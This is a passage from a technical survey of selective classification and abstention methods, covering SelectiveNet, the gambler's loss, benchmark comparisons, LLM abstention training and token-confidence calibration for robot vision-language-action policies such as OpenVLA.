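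These results do not show whether SelectiveNet's advantage came from a more accurate prediction head or from a selection head that was better at detecting errors, because the comparison gives all three methods the same error rate at full coverage. That rate, 6.79%, is evidently the ordinary network's.

The exam analogy suggests that each network should do best at the coverage it was trained for. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this by also setting each network's threshold for other coverages. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70% and 0.42% for softmax response. But at 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% did at least as well as the one trained for 80%, with error rates of 0.79% and 0.86% respectively. The training coverage seems to matter mainly when it is far from the coverage used. Someone who wants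 to vary the coverage widely might therefore need several networks.

SelectiveNet also works for regression, where softmax response is unavailable. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, predicting strength from age and seven ingredients. The mean squared error was 38.5 for SelectiveNet and 39.0 for dropout at full coverage, and 27.9 and 33.7 respectively at 70% coverage. Because the errors were nearly equal at full coverage, most of the gain at 70% must come from better selection of which predictions to keep. SelectiveNet also needed only one pass per prediction, compared with 200 for dropout. This is a single small dataset, and the comparison did not include an ensemble, but it suggests that a trained head is more useful in regression than in classification.

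### The gambler's loss

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives a loss for an abstention class from betting on horse races. A gambler bets a share p_j of their money on each horse j and keeps the remaining share r. A winning bet pays o times the stake, so if horse y wins, the gambler's money is multiplied by o·p_y + r. These factors multiply over many races, so the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if the bets maximize the average logarithm of the factor.

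To turn this into a classifier, treat each input as a race and the correct class as the winner. The bets are the class probabilities from the softmax, and the reserve is the probability of the abstention class. Since log(o·p_y + r) equals log o + log(p_y + r/o), and log o is a constant, maximizing growth is the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{r}{o}\right)$$

This is the gambler's loss, which equals the ordinary cross-entropy loss when r = 0 and log o when r = 1, whatever the correct class is. A reserve therefore works like insurance. With o = 2, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 with no reserve and 1.2 with a reserve of 0.6.

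To see when it is worth betting, suppose that an input belongs to class j with true probability q_j. Start with everything in reserve, and move a small share δ to class j. If j is correct, the quantity inside the logarithm grows by a fraction (o − 1)δ, and otherwise it shrinks by a fraction δ. The expected change in the logarithm is approximately

$$q_j(o-1)\delta - (1-q_j)\delta = (o\,q_j - 1)\,\delta$$

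This is positive only if q_j is greater than 1/o. Because the logarithm is concave, larger bets cannot help if small ones do not. The ideal model therefore reserves everything when no class has a probability above 1/o.

If one class has a probability q above 1/o and is the only class worth betting on, the model should choose r to maximize

$$q\log\left(1-r+\frac{r}{o}\right) + (1-q)\log\frac{r}{o}$$

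Setting the derivative to zero gives r = (1 − q)·o/(o − 1). For example, if three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and o = 2, the reserve is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the bet on the first class is 0.4. Another class would be worth a bet only if its probability were above r/o, which is 0.3 here. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 instead, no class is above 0.5, so the ideal model reserves everything even though the first class is the most likely.

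The payoff has to be between 1 and the number of classes m. Below 1, even a bet that is certain to win loses money. Above m, spreading the reserve evenly over all the classes returns more than keeping it, whichever class is correct, so the model never abstains.

The formula also shows that the ideal reserve contains little new information. With o = 2, it is 2(1 − q) if the top probability q is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so it ranks inputs exactly as the true top probability does, except that it ties all inputs with a top probability below 0.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities without training anything. They argue that the loss mainly helps the network learn better internal features.

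On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff o below 6.3 sometimes learned only to abstain, probably because abstaining gives the lowest loss when a new network can't yet tell the classes apart. Training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data) before switching to the gambler's loss fixed this.

With this schedule and o = 2.2, the network had an error rate of 0.66% at 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, lower than SelectiveNet's 0.86% and softmax response's 1.05%. But at 70% coverage, it did no better than softmax response and worse than SelectiveNet.

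The gambler-trained network was also the better classifier without abstaining. At full coverage, its error rate was 6.12%, compared with 6.79% for the ordinary network, or 67 fewer errors on 10,000 images. At 80% coverage, it made 31 fewer errors. Liu and colleagues note that the difference at full coverage complicates the comparison, but they consider the relative improvement large enough to show a real advantage at coverages of 80% and above. The house-number results support them, because the two networks were about equally accurate there at full coverage, but at 90% coverage the gambler-trained network had an error rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.89% for softmax response on the ordinary network.

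Even that result does not show that the abstention class itself is useful, because the new loss may also have improved the ordinary class probabilities. Liu and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by ignoring the gambler-trained network's abstention output and applying softmax response instead. This rejected almost exactly the same images as the abstention output had, which they took as a sign that the advantage came from better features.

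### Self-adaptive training

The gambler's loss uses the same payoff for every example and does not tell the network which ones are hard. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) addresses this by using the network's own predictions as a guide. For each training example, the method keeps a running average t of the network's predictions, starting from the original label. If t_y is the average for the labeled class and p_a is the probability of the abstention class, the loss is

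$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,t_y \log p_y + (1-t_y)\log p_a\,\right]$$

When the network learns an example easily, t_y stays close to 1 and the loss is almost the ordinary one. But the network may keep giving the labeled class a probability of only 0.2, perhaps because the label is wrong. If each update keeps 90% of the old average, t_y then falls from 1 to about 0.48 after ten updates, which puts more than half of the weight on the abstention class.

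For a fixed t_y, the loss is lowest when p_y = t_y and p_a = 1 − t_y. Training therefore pushes the abstention probability toward one minus the network's own average confidence in the label. Like the gambler's reserve, this probability is closely related to the class probabilities.

Self-adaptive training also produces a slightly more accurate classifier than gambler training. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), an extended version of the work, reports error rates on CIFAR-10 at full coverage of 6.05% for self-adaptive training and 6.12% for the gambler-trained network. Self-adaptive training is the relabeling method that did worse than a deep ensemble in Rabanser and Papernot's tests.

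### Ignoring the trained selection output

We can test directly whether a trained selection output is useful by replacing it with softmax response on the same network. The classifier is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the score. According to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026), Feng and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found that SelectiveNet and networks with an abstention class did better with softmax response than with the output trained for abstention.

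Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models. At 50% coverage, they found these error rates:

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, selection head | SelectiveNet, softmax response | Deep Gamblers, reserve | Deep Gamblers, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
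| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 15.5% | 15.4% | 21.8% | 14.4% |

Softmax response did better in every case, although the difference was negligible for SelectiveNet on Stanford Cars. The gap was most obvious at low coverage. On the 10% of CIFAR-100 images that the selection head scored highest, the network was wrong 9% of the time, compared with 1.1% on the 10% with the highest softmax response. The gap was often smaller at higher coverages, and on ImageNet-100 SelectiveNet's selection head was slightly ahead at 70% coverage.

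Mishra and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The selection head learns from the losses on the training images, but a large network can eventually classify nearly all of those images correctly, which leaves the head few errors to learn from. Overfitting also makes softmax response overconfident, but that can leave the ranking unchanged.

The gambler's reserve was almost useless for ranking predictions on ImageNet-100, where the error rate fell only from 20.8% at full coverage to 17.5% at 10% coverage. This result is so poor that the reserve's settings may be part of the cause. Liu and colleagues had warned that a high payoff makes the reserve so small that numerical errors affect it, and the network then does poorly at low coverage. Softmax response avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the reserve.

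Mishra and colleagues propose training the selection head to agree with softmax response instead of discarding it. Their SYNC loss adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss:

$$\mu\left(g(x) - \left(\max_j p_j(x)\right)^{\gamma}\right)^2$$

The weight μ sets the strength of the term, and γ determines how quickly the target falls as the top probability falls. If the top probability is 0.8, the target for g is 0.8 with γ = 1 and about 0.57 with γ = 2.5. The gradient flows through both g and the target, so the term also changes the class probabilities.

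With the SYNC loss, the selection head's error rate at 50% coverage on CIFAR-100 was 4.0%, down from 10.4% in the original SelectiveNet. But softmax response on the same kind of network was still better, at 3.5%. The head's error rate also depended heavily on γ. At 60% coverage, it was about 6% with γ = 0.5, 8.9% with γ = 1 and 12.8% with γ = 2.5.

The evidence for a trained head is better on ImageNet-100. At 50% coverage, the SYNC head had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 5.6% for softmax response on the same network and 4.5% for softmax response on the original SelectiveNet. On Stanford Cars, the head and softmax response were nearly tied. A trained head can therefore beat softmax response, but it clearly did so on only one of the three datasets, and only after being trained to imitate softmax response.

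These experiments don't test softmax response on an ordinarily trained network at reduced coverage, which would be a useful baseline. Mishra and colleagues report such a network's error rate only at full coverage, where it was 22.3% on CIFAR-100 (about one percentage point higher than with the SYNC loss) and 21.8% on ImageNet-100 (1.6 points higher). The special losses therefore seem to improve the classifier somewhat, even if their selection outputs are disappointing.

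### A comparison of 18 methods

Most early evidence for these methods came from the same few image datasets. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) judged that only SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers beat a threshold on an ordinary classifier's output, and only marginally. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana and colleagues ran a larger test of 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets.

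Every method used the same network architecture on a given dataset, and each method's settings were tuned. Thresholds were set on held-out data for seven coverages between 70% and 99%. To compare easy and hard datasets, each method's error rate on the accepted inputs was divided by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. The results below are averages of this relative error for some of the best and worst methods.

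| Datasets | Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two classes | Ensemble, softmax response | 0.182 | 0.117 | 36% |
| | Softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 | 36% |
| | SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 | 14% |
| | REG | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |
| Two classes | Ensemble, softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 25% |
| | Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 26% |
| | REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 3% |
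| | Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | 8% |

At 99% coverage, a method rejects almost nothing, so its error rate mostly reflects the quality of the classifier. The drop in error rate from 99% to 70% coverage roughly measures how well the score finds errors. By this measure, the ensemble's score was no better than a single network's. The ensemble did better on datasets with more than two classes because it was a better classifier, and it had almost no advantage on datasets with two classes.

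Deep Gamblers did poorly on both counts with two classes. This may be partly because the payoff must then lie between 1 and 2, a narrow range between values that make the network always abstain and values that make it never abstain.

REG and SELE train a classifier on half of the training data and a separate model on the other half to estimate where the classifier goes wrong. REG predicts the classifier's loss on each input, while SELE learns to rank inputs by that loss. The split gives the second model more errors to learn from, since a classifier makes few on its own training examples, but it leaves the classifier with less training data. The smaller training set could explain the high relative errors at 99% coverage, but it does not explain why REG's relative error failed to fall as it rejected more inputs on datasets with more than two classes.

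The ensemble with softmax response, which averaged the top probabilities of ten networks, ranked first at every coverage in the comparison by Pugnana and colleagues. But the leading group, whose members did not differ significantly, included 8 to 14 of the 18 methods, depending on the coverage and the type of dataset. Softmax response on one network, self-adaptive training, and SelectiveNet with softmax response in place of its own selection head were never significantly worse than the best methods. Deep Gamblers, the original SelectiveNet, REG, SELE and an ensemble scored by the entropy of its outputs were each significantly worse at least once. The two SelectiveNet results fit the finding by Feng and colleagues.

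Tuning took so much computation that Pugnana and colleagues tuned SelectiveNet for only three of the seven coverages, which could have hurt its results in particular. They also used a single training/test split per dataset and resampled only the test data, so the significance tests do not account for variation between training runs. Still, a large and general advantage for trained abstention should have shown up across 44 datasets.

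Training a network to abstain also did not make it reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Pugnana and colleagues gave the networks images made of random pixels. An ideal method would reject all of them, but no method did so on every dataset. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random images. Ensembles were best on average. They accepted 22% of the random images when scored by entropy and 35% when scored by softmax response. Entropy was therefore better than softmax response at recognizing meaningless inputs, although it was worse at finding ordinary mistakes.

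Most methods also abstain more often on rare classes. SelectiveNet was the most uneven across seven two-class datasets where the smaller class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At 70% coverage, the smaller class's share of the inputs SelectiveNet accepted was only 37.5% of its share of the whole dataset. The figure was 41% for Deep Gamblers and below 50% for 11 of the 18 methods. The overall error rate can therefore fall partly because the model answers fewer of the rare cases, which may be the important ones.

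### Better answers or better abstention?

The same question applies to language models, because developers can train them to reply "I don't know". A model trained this way has a single coverage, while thresholding an ordinary model's confidence can produce any coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at the same coverage and divided the difference in error rates into two parts.

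Both approaches start from the same model, which has an error rate of r₀ when it answers everything. At coverage c, the error rate is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers that it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

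Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After abstention training, it answers 80 of them. Among those 80, training corrected six wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. Of the 20 abstentions, 15 are on questions the model originally got wrong. That leaves 40 − 4 − 15 = 21 errors, an error rate of 26.25%. In the formula, this is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.75. If a threshold on the original model also puts 15 of its 20 abstentions on wrong answers, it leaves 25 errors, so the four-error difference comes entirely from the answers that training changed.

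Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They tested TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's average log-probability, and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from its answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points.

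If so, training the model only to answer correctly and adding a separate confidence score afterwards should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model using reinforcement learning with no reward for abstaining. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. At the same coverage as TruthRL, this combination had an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.5% for a probe on the original model.

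The combination did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Nearly all of its average lead came from one model that reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 percentage points. The two approaches are therefore roughly equal in accuracy, but coverage can be adjusted with the separate score. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining it moved its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

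Training for accuracy can damage a model's own confidence scores. In one of the three models, the AUROC of the log-probability score and of semantic entropy often fell substantially, even though the answers improved. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the updated model. A trained rejector can therefore be useful when a model's own probabilities are poor, and it can be added after the main training.

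## Can action-token probabilities replace the class probability?

A classifier's top probability is useful for abstaining because it estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A tokenized policy also outputs probabilities, but it learns them from demonstrations, so they estimate how likely a demonstrator is to make each movement. Several movements may work equally well, nobody labels individual movements as right or wrong, and the outcome becomes clear only when the episode ends.

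In the mug example, suppose the routes 10 centimeters to the left and right are equally common. A policy that has learned both gives each a probability of about 0.5, and its sampled positions have a standard deviation of about 10 centimeters. By either measure it is very uncertain, yet it succeeds whichever route it takes. Another policy might have seen only demonstrations that went left, always with the mug in the same place, and memorized that movement, giving "left" a probability of 0.99. If someone moves the mug into that path, the probability can stay at 0.99 while the arm hits the mug. With Chow's rule and an abstention cost of 0.2, the robot would abstain under the first policy, although both routes are safe, and would act under the second and hit the mug.

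*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point with a two-step task. The first action decides whether the task succeeds, and the second has no effect. An optimal policy can choose the second action at random, with a probability of 0.5, and still succeed in every episode. The paper's practical example is a robot moving with an empty gripper. If demonstrators opened and closed the empty gripper at random, a policy trained on their demonstrations will be uncertain about a command that doesn't matter.

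The proper counterpart of the class probability is the probability that the episode will succeed, given everything observed so far. In reinforcement learning, this probability is called the value function. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that it minimizes the average squared difference between a forecast made partway through the episode and the final outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A policy trained to imitate demonstrations doesn't output this probability, so token probabilities can only be a substitute for it.

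### From 256 bins to one score

Neighboring action bins represent nearly the same movement, whereas the classes in an image dataset are usually different things. Each of OpenVLA's 256 bins covers about 0.4% of a dimension's range, so if the policy spreads its probability evenly over ten neighboring bins, its likely movements span only about 4% of the range. The table compares this case with the two policies from the mug example, simplified to one dimension.

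| Distribution over bins | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each of ten neighboring bins | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 on "left", 0.5 on "right" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 on a memorized "left", 0.01 on another bin | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Both scores rank the memorized movement as the most trustworthy and the ten nearly identical movements as the least. A score could account for physical distance by first converting the bins back into movements. *ActionPiece* (2026) measures whether the physical distances between actions keep their order after tokenization, but it does so to improve the policy's performance. The token scores tested below treat neighboring and distant bins alike.

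An OpenVLA action also has seven tokens, so an engineer has to combine seven distributions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lists four common options: the mean or maximum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, and the mean or maximum of their entropies. With a fixed number of tokens, the mean negative log-probability ranks actions in the same order as the product of the probabilities, and the maximum ranks them in the same order as the smallest probability. Averaging the probabilities themselves can give a different order:

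| | Seven token probabilities | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | six at 0.95, one at 0.30 | 0.857 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Action B | all at 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

A scores slightly higher on the mean, but B scores higher on the minimum and the product. B is probably the better choice if A's uncertain token controls the gripper as it closes on a glass, but A's uncertainty is harmless if that token controls an empty gripper.

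The mean can also stay high when the policy splits its probability between routes. OpenVLA generates its tokens in order, and each token's distribution depends on the tokens before it. After picking "left" with a probability of 0.5, the policy might give each of the other six tokens 0.99. The mean is then 0.92, while the product is 0.47.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, propose a score called self-uncertainty. It compares a token's distribution p with two reference distributions. One, q_low, puts a probability of 1 − ε on the top token and divides the small remainder ε among the others. The other, q_high, gives all V tokens the same probability. The score is

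$$u = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{low}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{high}})$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Choi and colleagues intend the score to reflect both the overall spread of the distribution and the policy's commitment to its top choice. But the entropy of p appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

$$u = (1-p_{\max})\log\frac{V-1}{\varepsilon} - p_{\max}\log(1-\varepsilon) - \log V$$

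Self-uncertainty, u, depends only on the top probability, p_max. With 256 tokens and ε = 0.001, for example, u is about 6.9 − 12.4·p_max. Self-uncertainty is therefore equivalent to softmax response for ranking tokens.

Choi and colleagues use the score to change how the robot acts, not to make it abstain. When u is high, the policy samples its action tokens more randomly, and when u rises above its recent average, the image encoder spreads its attention more widely. This raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Long, the suite of multi-step tasks, from 52.7% to 63.3%. Replacing u with the top probability in the same system gave 56.0%, and replacing it with entropy gave 55.4%. Because u contains no more information than the top probability, its advantage over that score must come from how the system converts each score into an adjustment. These success rates don't measure how well any of the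 scores would identify failures.

Some newer policies use tokenizers that compress a whole action chunk, so a token no longer corresponds to a single action dimension. The tokenizer of π0-FAST, a tokenized version of π0, produces a varying number of tokens for chunks of the same length. An engineer can't give the gripper token more weight, because no single token controls the gripper.

Uncertainty also depends on the tokenizer. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compares ways of encoding 16 actions as 14 tokens for the same kind of policy. One method's tokens had 0.75 bits less entropy at each position than another's, although both encoded the same demonstrations. A threshold chosen for one tokenizer may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

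### Is OpenVLA's token confidence calibrated?

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested OpenVLA on three LIBERO suites, with 500 episodes in each. Their baseline confidence is the mean of the seven top probabilities:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k\, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

Here t is the time step, d the action dimension and k the bin. In most of the experiments, the score was computed before the robot moved, when it would be safest to abstain.

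They sorted the episodes by confidence into 12 groups of equal size and computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its success rate. They also reported the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better for both. The last column below adds a baseline, the Brier score s(1 − s) of a constant forecast equal to the suite's success rate s.

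| Suite | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |

On all three suites, the token confidence was a slightly worse forecast than the constant, which gives every episode the same probability. Miscalibration explains part of this, but removing its contribution still leaves Brier scores of roughly 0.139, 0.103 and 0.178, only a little better than the constant forecasts. The probabilities before the first movement therefore contained little information about which episodes would succeed.

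Zollo and Zemel also found that calibration error was lower where OpenVLA succeeded more often, and concluded that good performance and good calibration do not conflict. This relationship could partly be an automatic result of higher success rates. If a policy reported a confidence of 0.9 in every episode, its calibration error would fall as its success rate rose from 76% to 88%, but the score would still be useless for abstaining.

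The paper proposes two ways to improve the score. One is a prompt ensemble, in which a language model rephrases the instruction 20 times, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "lift the black bowl". The final score averages the policy's confidence across these versions. This reduced the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.052 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.039 on Object, and from 0.151 to 0.115 on Goal. The Brier scores improved much less, falling to 0.145, 0.105 and 0.197 respectively. The ensemble also helped two compressed versions of OpenVLA.

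A deep ensemble averages the probability of each class across its members and takes the highest average, so an even split between two classes gives a score of about 0.5. A prompt ensemble averages the top probability from each version of the prompt, whatever action it belongs to. If half the versions lead to "left" at 0.99 and half to "right" at 0.99, the score is still 0.99. A prompt ensemble can therefore reduce noise from the wording without detecting that the wording changes the action.

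The other proposal starts from the finding that some dimensions are much better calibrated than others. The calibration error varied by up to a factor of five between dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate Platt scaling function to each one:

$$\tilde c_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\sigma\!\left(\alpha_d \max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)} + \beta_d\right)$$

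σ is the sigmoid function, and α_d and β_d are estimated from past episodes. Using a separate function for each dimension reduced the calibration error by more than 20% in some cases, compared with one function for the overall score. Unlike a single function, separate functions can also change how episodes rank. For example, if α_d is close to zero, dimension d adds nearly the same amount to every score and has little effect on the ranking. The experiment measured only calibration, so it is unclear whether the new ranking was better for abstaining.

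### When during an episode is the score useful?

The token probabilities become more informative once the robot has started the task. Zollo and Zemel computed them at 100 points in each episode and found that calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then leveled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed episodes also tended to be widest near the midpoint. They suggest letting the robot do a part of the task known to be safe, such as moving its gripper above a wine glass, before deciding whether to continue.

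This would be harder to apply than it sounds, because the midpoint of an episode is unknown until the episode ends. Failed episodes also usually continue until the simulator's time limit, so a comparison at the same percentage of completion uses a later moment in failed episodes than in successful ones.

Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the episode but usually increased the calibration error. The average gave failed episodes relatively low scores, which is useful for abstention, but the scores were still much too high as estimates of the probability of success.

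Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that averaging over a whole episode can hide the moment when something goes wrong. Suppose a failed episode of 300 steps has an entropy of 0.5, except for 30 steps at 2.0 when the gripper misses its object. Its mean entropy is 0.65, so a successful episode with a steady entropy of 0.7 looks riskier. Scoring each episode by its highest average over any 70 consecutive steps instead gives the failed episode 1.14 and the successful one 0.7.

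They tested this on OpenVLA, averaging entropy over the seven dimensions at each step. They also tried giving more weight to steps where a command reversed direction, because a shaking arm might be about to fail. Finally, they tuned the window length, the weight on reversals and the weight of each dimension on half of the episodes. These are the AUROCs on the other half:

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
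|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy over the episode | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest 70-step average | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest 60-step average, with more weight on reversals | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All settings tuned on the same suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| All settings tuned on Spatial | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.715 |

Most of the improvement came from the window. On LIBERO-Long, AUROC was highest with windows of roughly 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. Using only the most uncertain step did worse than the ordinary mean, because successful episodes also have brief spikes in uncertainty. The settings tuned on Spatial worked well on the other suites, so the result doesn't depend entirely on tuning for a particular suite.

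The role of shaking is less clear. The tuned settings put a weight of 0.95 on reversals for Spatial and Long but only 0.05 for Object and Goal, so uncertainty during reversals had almost no effect on the score for those two suites. On Goal, however, the 60-step score that gave reversals more weight did better than the tuned one. The gripper's weight was more consistent, reaching the maximum allowed value on all four suites. This makes sense because many failures happen when the robot grasps or releases something.

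Episode length may also explain part of the gain from the window. A failed episode that runs to the time limit contains more windows, and the maximum over more windows tends to be higher. The poor result for single steps suggests that length is not the whole explanation, but a test at a fixed time would be stronger evidence. The AUROCs also use complete episodes, so they don't show how early the robot could have stopped.

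Choosing a threshold was another problem. On Object, the fully tuned score had a much higher AUROC than the mean entropy. But with a threshold chosen on the tuning episodes, it classified only 69.2% of the test episodes correctly, compared with 74.4% for the mean entropy. OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of all Object episodes, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate as the tuned score.

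### Results for other policies and tasks

*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another, and putting it in a container. The study ran each model on each task in 500 simulated scenes. Engineers watched the 908 successful episodes and rated each as high, medium or low quality, based on hesitation, collisions and dropped objects.

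Valle and colleagues calculated four token scores: the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, the entropy, and a similar measure of spread called DeepGini. Because π0 generates actions by flow matching, they took its token probabilities from an earlier stage of the model. Those probabilities do not directly determine the movement.

For picking up objects, lower top probabilities went with lower quality in all three models. The rank correlation was 0.44 for OpenVLA, 0.60 for π0 and 0.55 for SpatialVLA. For moving one object near another, the correlation was −0.09 for OpenVLA. For putting one object on another, it was −0.66 for π0, so π0's top probabilities tended to be higher when it did the task badly. Entropy had a correlation of 0.37 on the same episodes, so the two scores had opposite relationships with quality.

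The scores were just as inconsistent at separating success from failure. On the picking task, the top probability separated SpatialVLA's high-quality successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.89, but its low-quality successes with an AUROC of 0.52. For OpenVLA, the figures were 0.47 and 0.28, so its low-quality successes usually had lower token confidence than its failures. An abstention threshold would therefore stop robots that were about to recover and let many failing ones continue.

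Valle and colleagues observed that when an OpenVLA robot failed, it often did not move at all, perhaps because the model had not located the object. Scores based on unstable movement would indicate that such an episode is very safe, so Valle and colleagues suggest a separate check that the robot is moving.

Those movement scores were otherwise among the most useful in the study. One measures how abruptly the commands change speed, computed from three consecutive actions as a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}. It or a similar score correlated moderately or strongly with human ratings in 8 of 12 model-task combinations. For π0 on the picking task, the correlation was 0.83. The calculation uses only the actions, so it also works for policies without token probabilities.

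The token scores are fast to compute. Valle and colleagues found that they added 0.013 seconds per decision for OpenVLA, whose ordinary inference took 0.36 seconds. They added 0.07 seconds for π0 and 0.15 seconds for SpatialVLA. Measuring the spread of actions over four repeated inferences added more than a second for every model, and it was uninformative in half of the combinations because the repeated actions were identical.

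### Training a model to interpret the token scores

A small trained model can learn which patterns of uncertainty matter, whereas a fixed formula treats a given amount of uncertainty the same way wherever it occurs. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained such a model for π0-FAST, whose tokens do not correspond to individual actions. For each token, it recorded the entropy, the negative log-probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty calculated from the raw logits. A transformer with about 300,000 parameters read the sequence of these values for a whole chunk and predicted whether the robot needed help.

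Karli and colleagues trained the model in two ways. For strong supervision, an expert applied the label "needs help" to every chunk that did not contribute to the task. For weak supervision, each episode had only a success or failure label, and the model had to learn which chunks predicted failure. The comparison method used a single threshold on either entropy or perplexity, a measure based on the average negative log-probability. They set this threshold to miss at most 20% of the calls for help in the calibration data.

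On 160 episodes with a real robot arm, the model trained with expert labels caught 78% of the chunks that needed help, and 80% of its alarms were correct. The entropy threshold caught 82%, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information that the single threshold did not capture.

The advantage shrank when Karli and colleagues changed the positions of objects or introduced new ones. The trained model caught only 43% of the chunks that needed help, although 73% of its alarms were still correct. The entropy threshold caught 75%, with 45% of its alarms correct. Under these conditions, a robot that must not miss many failures might be safer with the simple threshold, despite the interruptions from more false alarms.

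Labels for whole episodes are much easier to collect, but the model trained on them was slower to ask for help. In a real-time test, it asked 0.12 times per successful episode, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on expert labels. In failed episodes, it first asked at about the eighth decision instead of the sixth.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues offer temporal-difference learning as a better way to learn from episode labels. The usual method trains the prediction at every step to match the final outcome. If the robot drops a cup just before the end, every earlier step is labeled "failure", even those where everything was going well. Temporal-difference learning instead trains each prediction to match the prediction at the next step, and only the last one to match the outcome. An early prediction can then draw on the outcomes of many episodes that passed through similar situations.

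Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' predictor used only the sequence of action probabilities, and it matched or beat the calibration of SAFE, which reads a VLA's internal activations. Part of the gain came from the training method, since temporal-difference learning also improved a predictor that used SAFE's own inputs. Still, the result shows that action probabilities can be useful even when the engineer cannot access the model's internals. The researchers could not apply the probability-based predictor to π0, because its continuous actions have no comparable probabilities.

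### Training the token probabilities themselves

Another option is to change the policy so that its own probabilities reflect success. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, did this for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long. The method pairs a moment from a successful episode with a moment from a failed episode of the same task, at about the same percentage of each episode's length. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the mean top probabilities at the two moments, the loss is

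$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^{+} + c^{-})\right]^2$$

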